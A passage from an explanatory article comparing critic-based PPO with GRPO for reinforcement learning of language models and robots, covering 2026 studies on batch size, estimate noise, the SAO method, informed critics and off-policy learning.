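Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, tested several of these explanations in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared the advantage estimates of PPO and GRPO while keeping the rest of the policy update the same. Their theory treats each update as an arrow that should point in the direction of fastest improvement. The expected agreement between the two directions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, is roughly

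c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of attempts per update, ν measures the noise in the estimate, and c is the agreement that remains when B is very large. A critic usually reduces the noise, but its errors can lower c.

As an invented example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 4,000. With only 128 attempts per update, the critic helps, and PPO's agreement is 0.36 compared with GRPO's 0.17. With 16,384 attempts, the critic lowers agreement, and PPO reaches 0.79 compared with GRPO's 0.85.

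The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On HalfCheetah with episodes of 200 actions, two of the three versions of PPO still led GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update, the largest number tested. On short maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts, but GRPO matched or beat every version with 1,024 or more.

In longer tasks, where a language model worked at the command line, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO with 128 or 512 attempts, and the two tied with 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time. These command-line results each come from a single training run, so they are less certain than the others.

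Wei and colleagues also measured the noise directly on the control tasks. For GRPO on HalfCheetah, ν rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. So a critic might be valuable for a simulated robot and unnecessary for a short maths problem, even without overfitting. This explanation is less certain for language models, because they didn't measure the noise there and language tasks differ from control tasks in many other ways.

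### Critics in use again

Some developers have gone back to using critics. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but used PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, released in 2026. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the tasks had become so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which made group averages awkward. Hou and Li, who developed the method during internships at Z.ai, add that GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group while the finished attempts go out of date.

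Hou and colleagues compare the method, SAO, with GRPO on a smaller model. SAO makes one attempt per prompt and judges it with a critic. It also has a stricter rule for ignoring outdated data, so they added that rule to GRPO to make the comparison fairer.

| Benchmark | Standard GRPO | GRPO with the stricter rule | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (maths) | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
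| HMMT November 2025 (maths) | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench (maths) | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, and the table gives its scores from before the collapse. A paper that used it as the only baseline could have reported a 20-point gain on BeyondAIME. The gain over the fairer baseline is 4 points, which is the most that can be attributed to single-attempt training with a critic. Weak baselines are therefore still a problem, although the researchers addressed it themselves in this case.

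Hou and colleagues pretrained SAO's critic on a large amount of data, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze part of its network. Performance dropped when they left out the second update or the freezing. An earlier critic-based method, VAPO, collapsed in their setting. SAO's critic training adds choices that need tuning, of the kind Nair complained about, and the need for them may explain why simpler critics had given disappointing results.

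Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI improved critics in a different way, by showing them information during training that was hidden from the language model, such as the correct answer. On one set of reasoning puzzles, both ordinary and better-informed critics beat the group average. On a task about predicting what programs do, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while a critic that could see the model's other attempts did better. Each comparison used only two or three seeds.

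Robotics researchers use value functions too. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained with a critic that estimates progress on a task. In *ACRO* (2026), a critic predicts whether a simulated robot will succeed as it makes an attempt. Comparing the critic's lowest estimates from a successful and a failed attempt identifies the successful one 94% of the time on one benchmark and 97% on another.

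Off-policy learning is harder to assess because the term covers a wide range of methods. Language-model systems often train on answers from slightly older versions of the model, which is mildly off-policy. Wei and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four versions in their command-line experiments. Hou and colleagues treat this lag as a problem to limit, whereas DQN reuses much older experience by design.

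The more ambitious form, learning action values from large stores of old data, has not made a similar comeback in language-model training. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, an essay by a researcher who works mainly on off-policy RL, attributes this to biased training targets. Q-learning trains each value estimate on other estimates, and the essay argues that the resulting bias stops the method from scaling to long, complex tasks. The critic in the ventilation study had a related weakness. It was good enough to train the TD3 controller, but it picked the best of several proposed actions in only 5 of 10 situations.

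These problems could explain why off-policy learning disappointed researchers even if its benchmark gains were real. They could also have been easy to miss on benchmarks with short tasks and data that was easy to collect, in which case Nair would be partly right about the benchmarks. The fact that researchers stopped using value functions and later returned to them doesn't show how much of the published progress was overfitting, because value functions are much older than the Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks, and the disputed gains came from particular ways of learning and using them.
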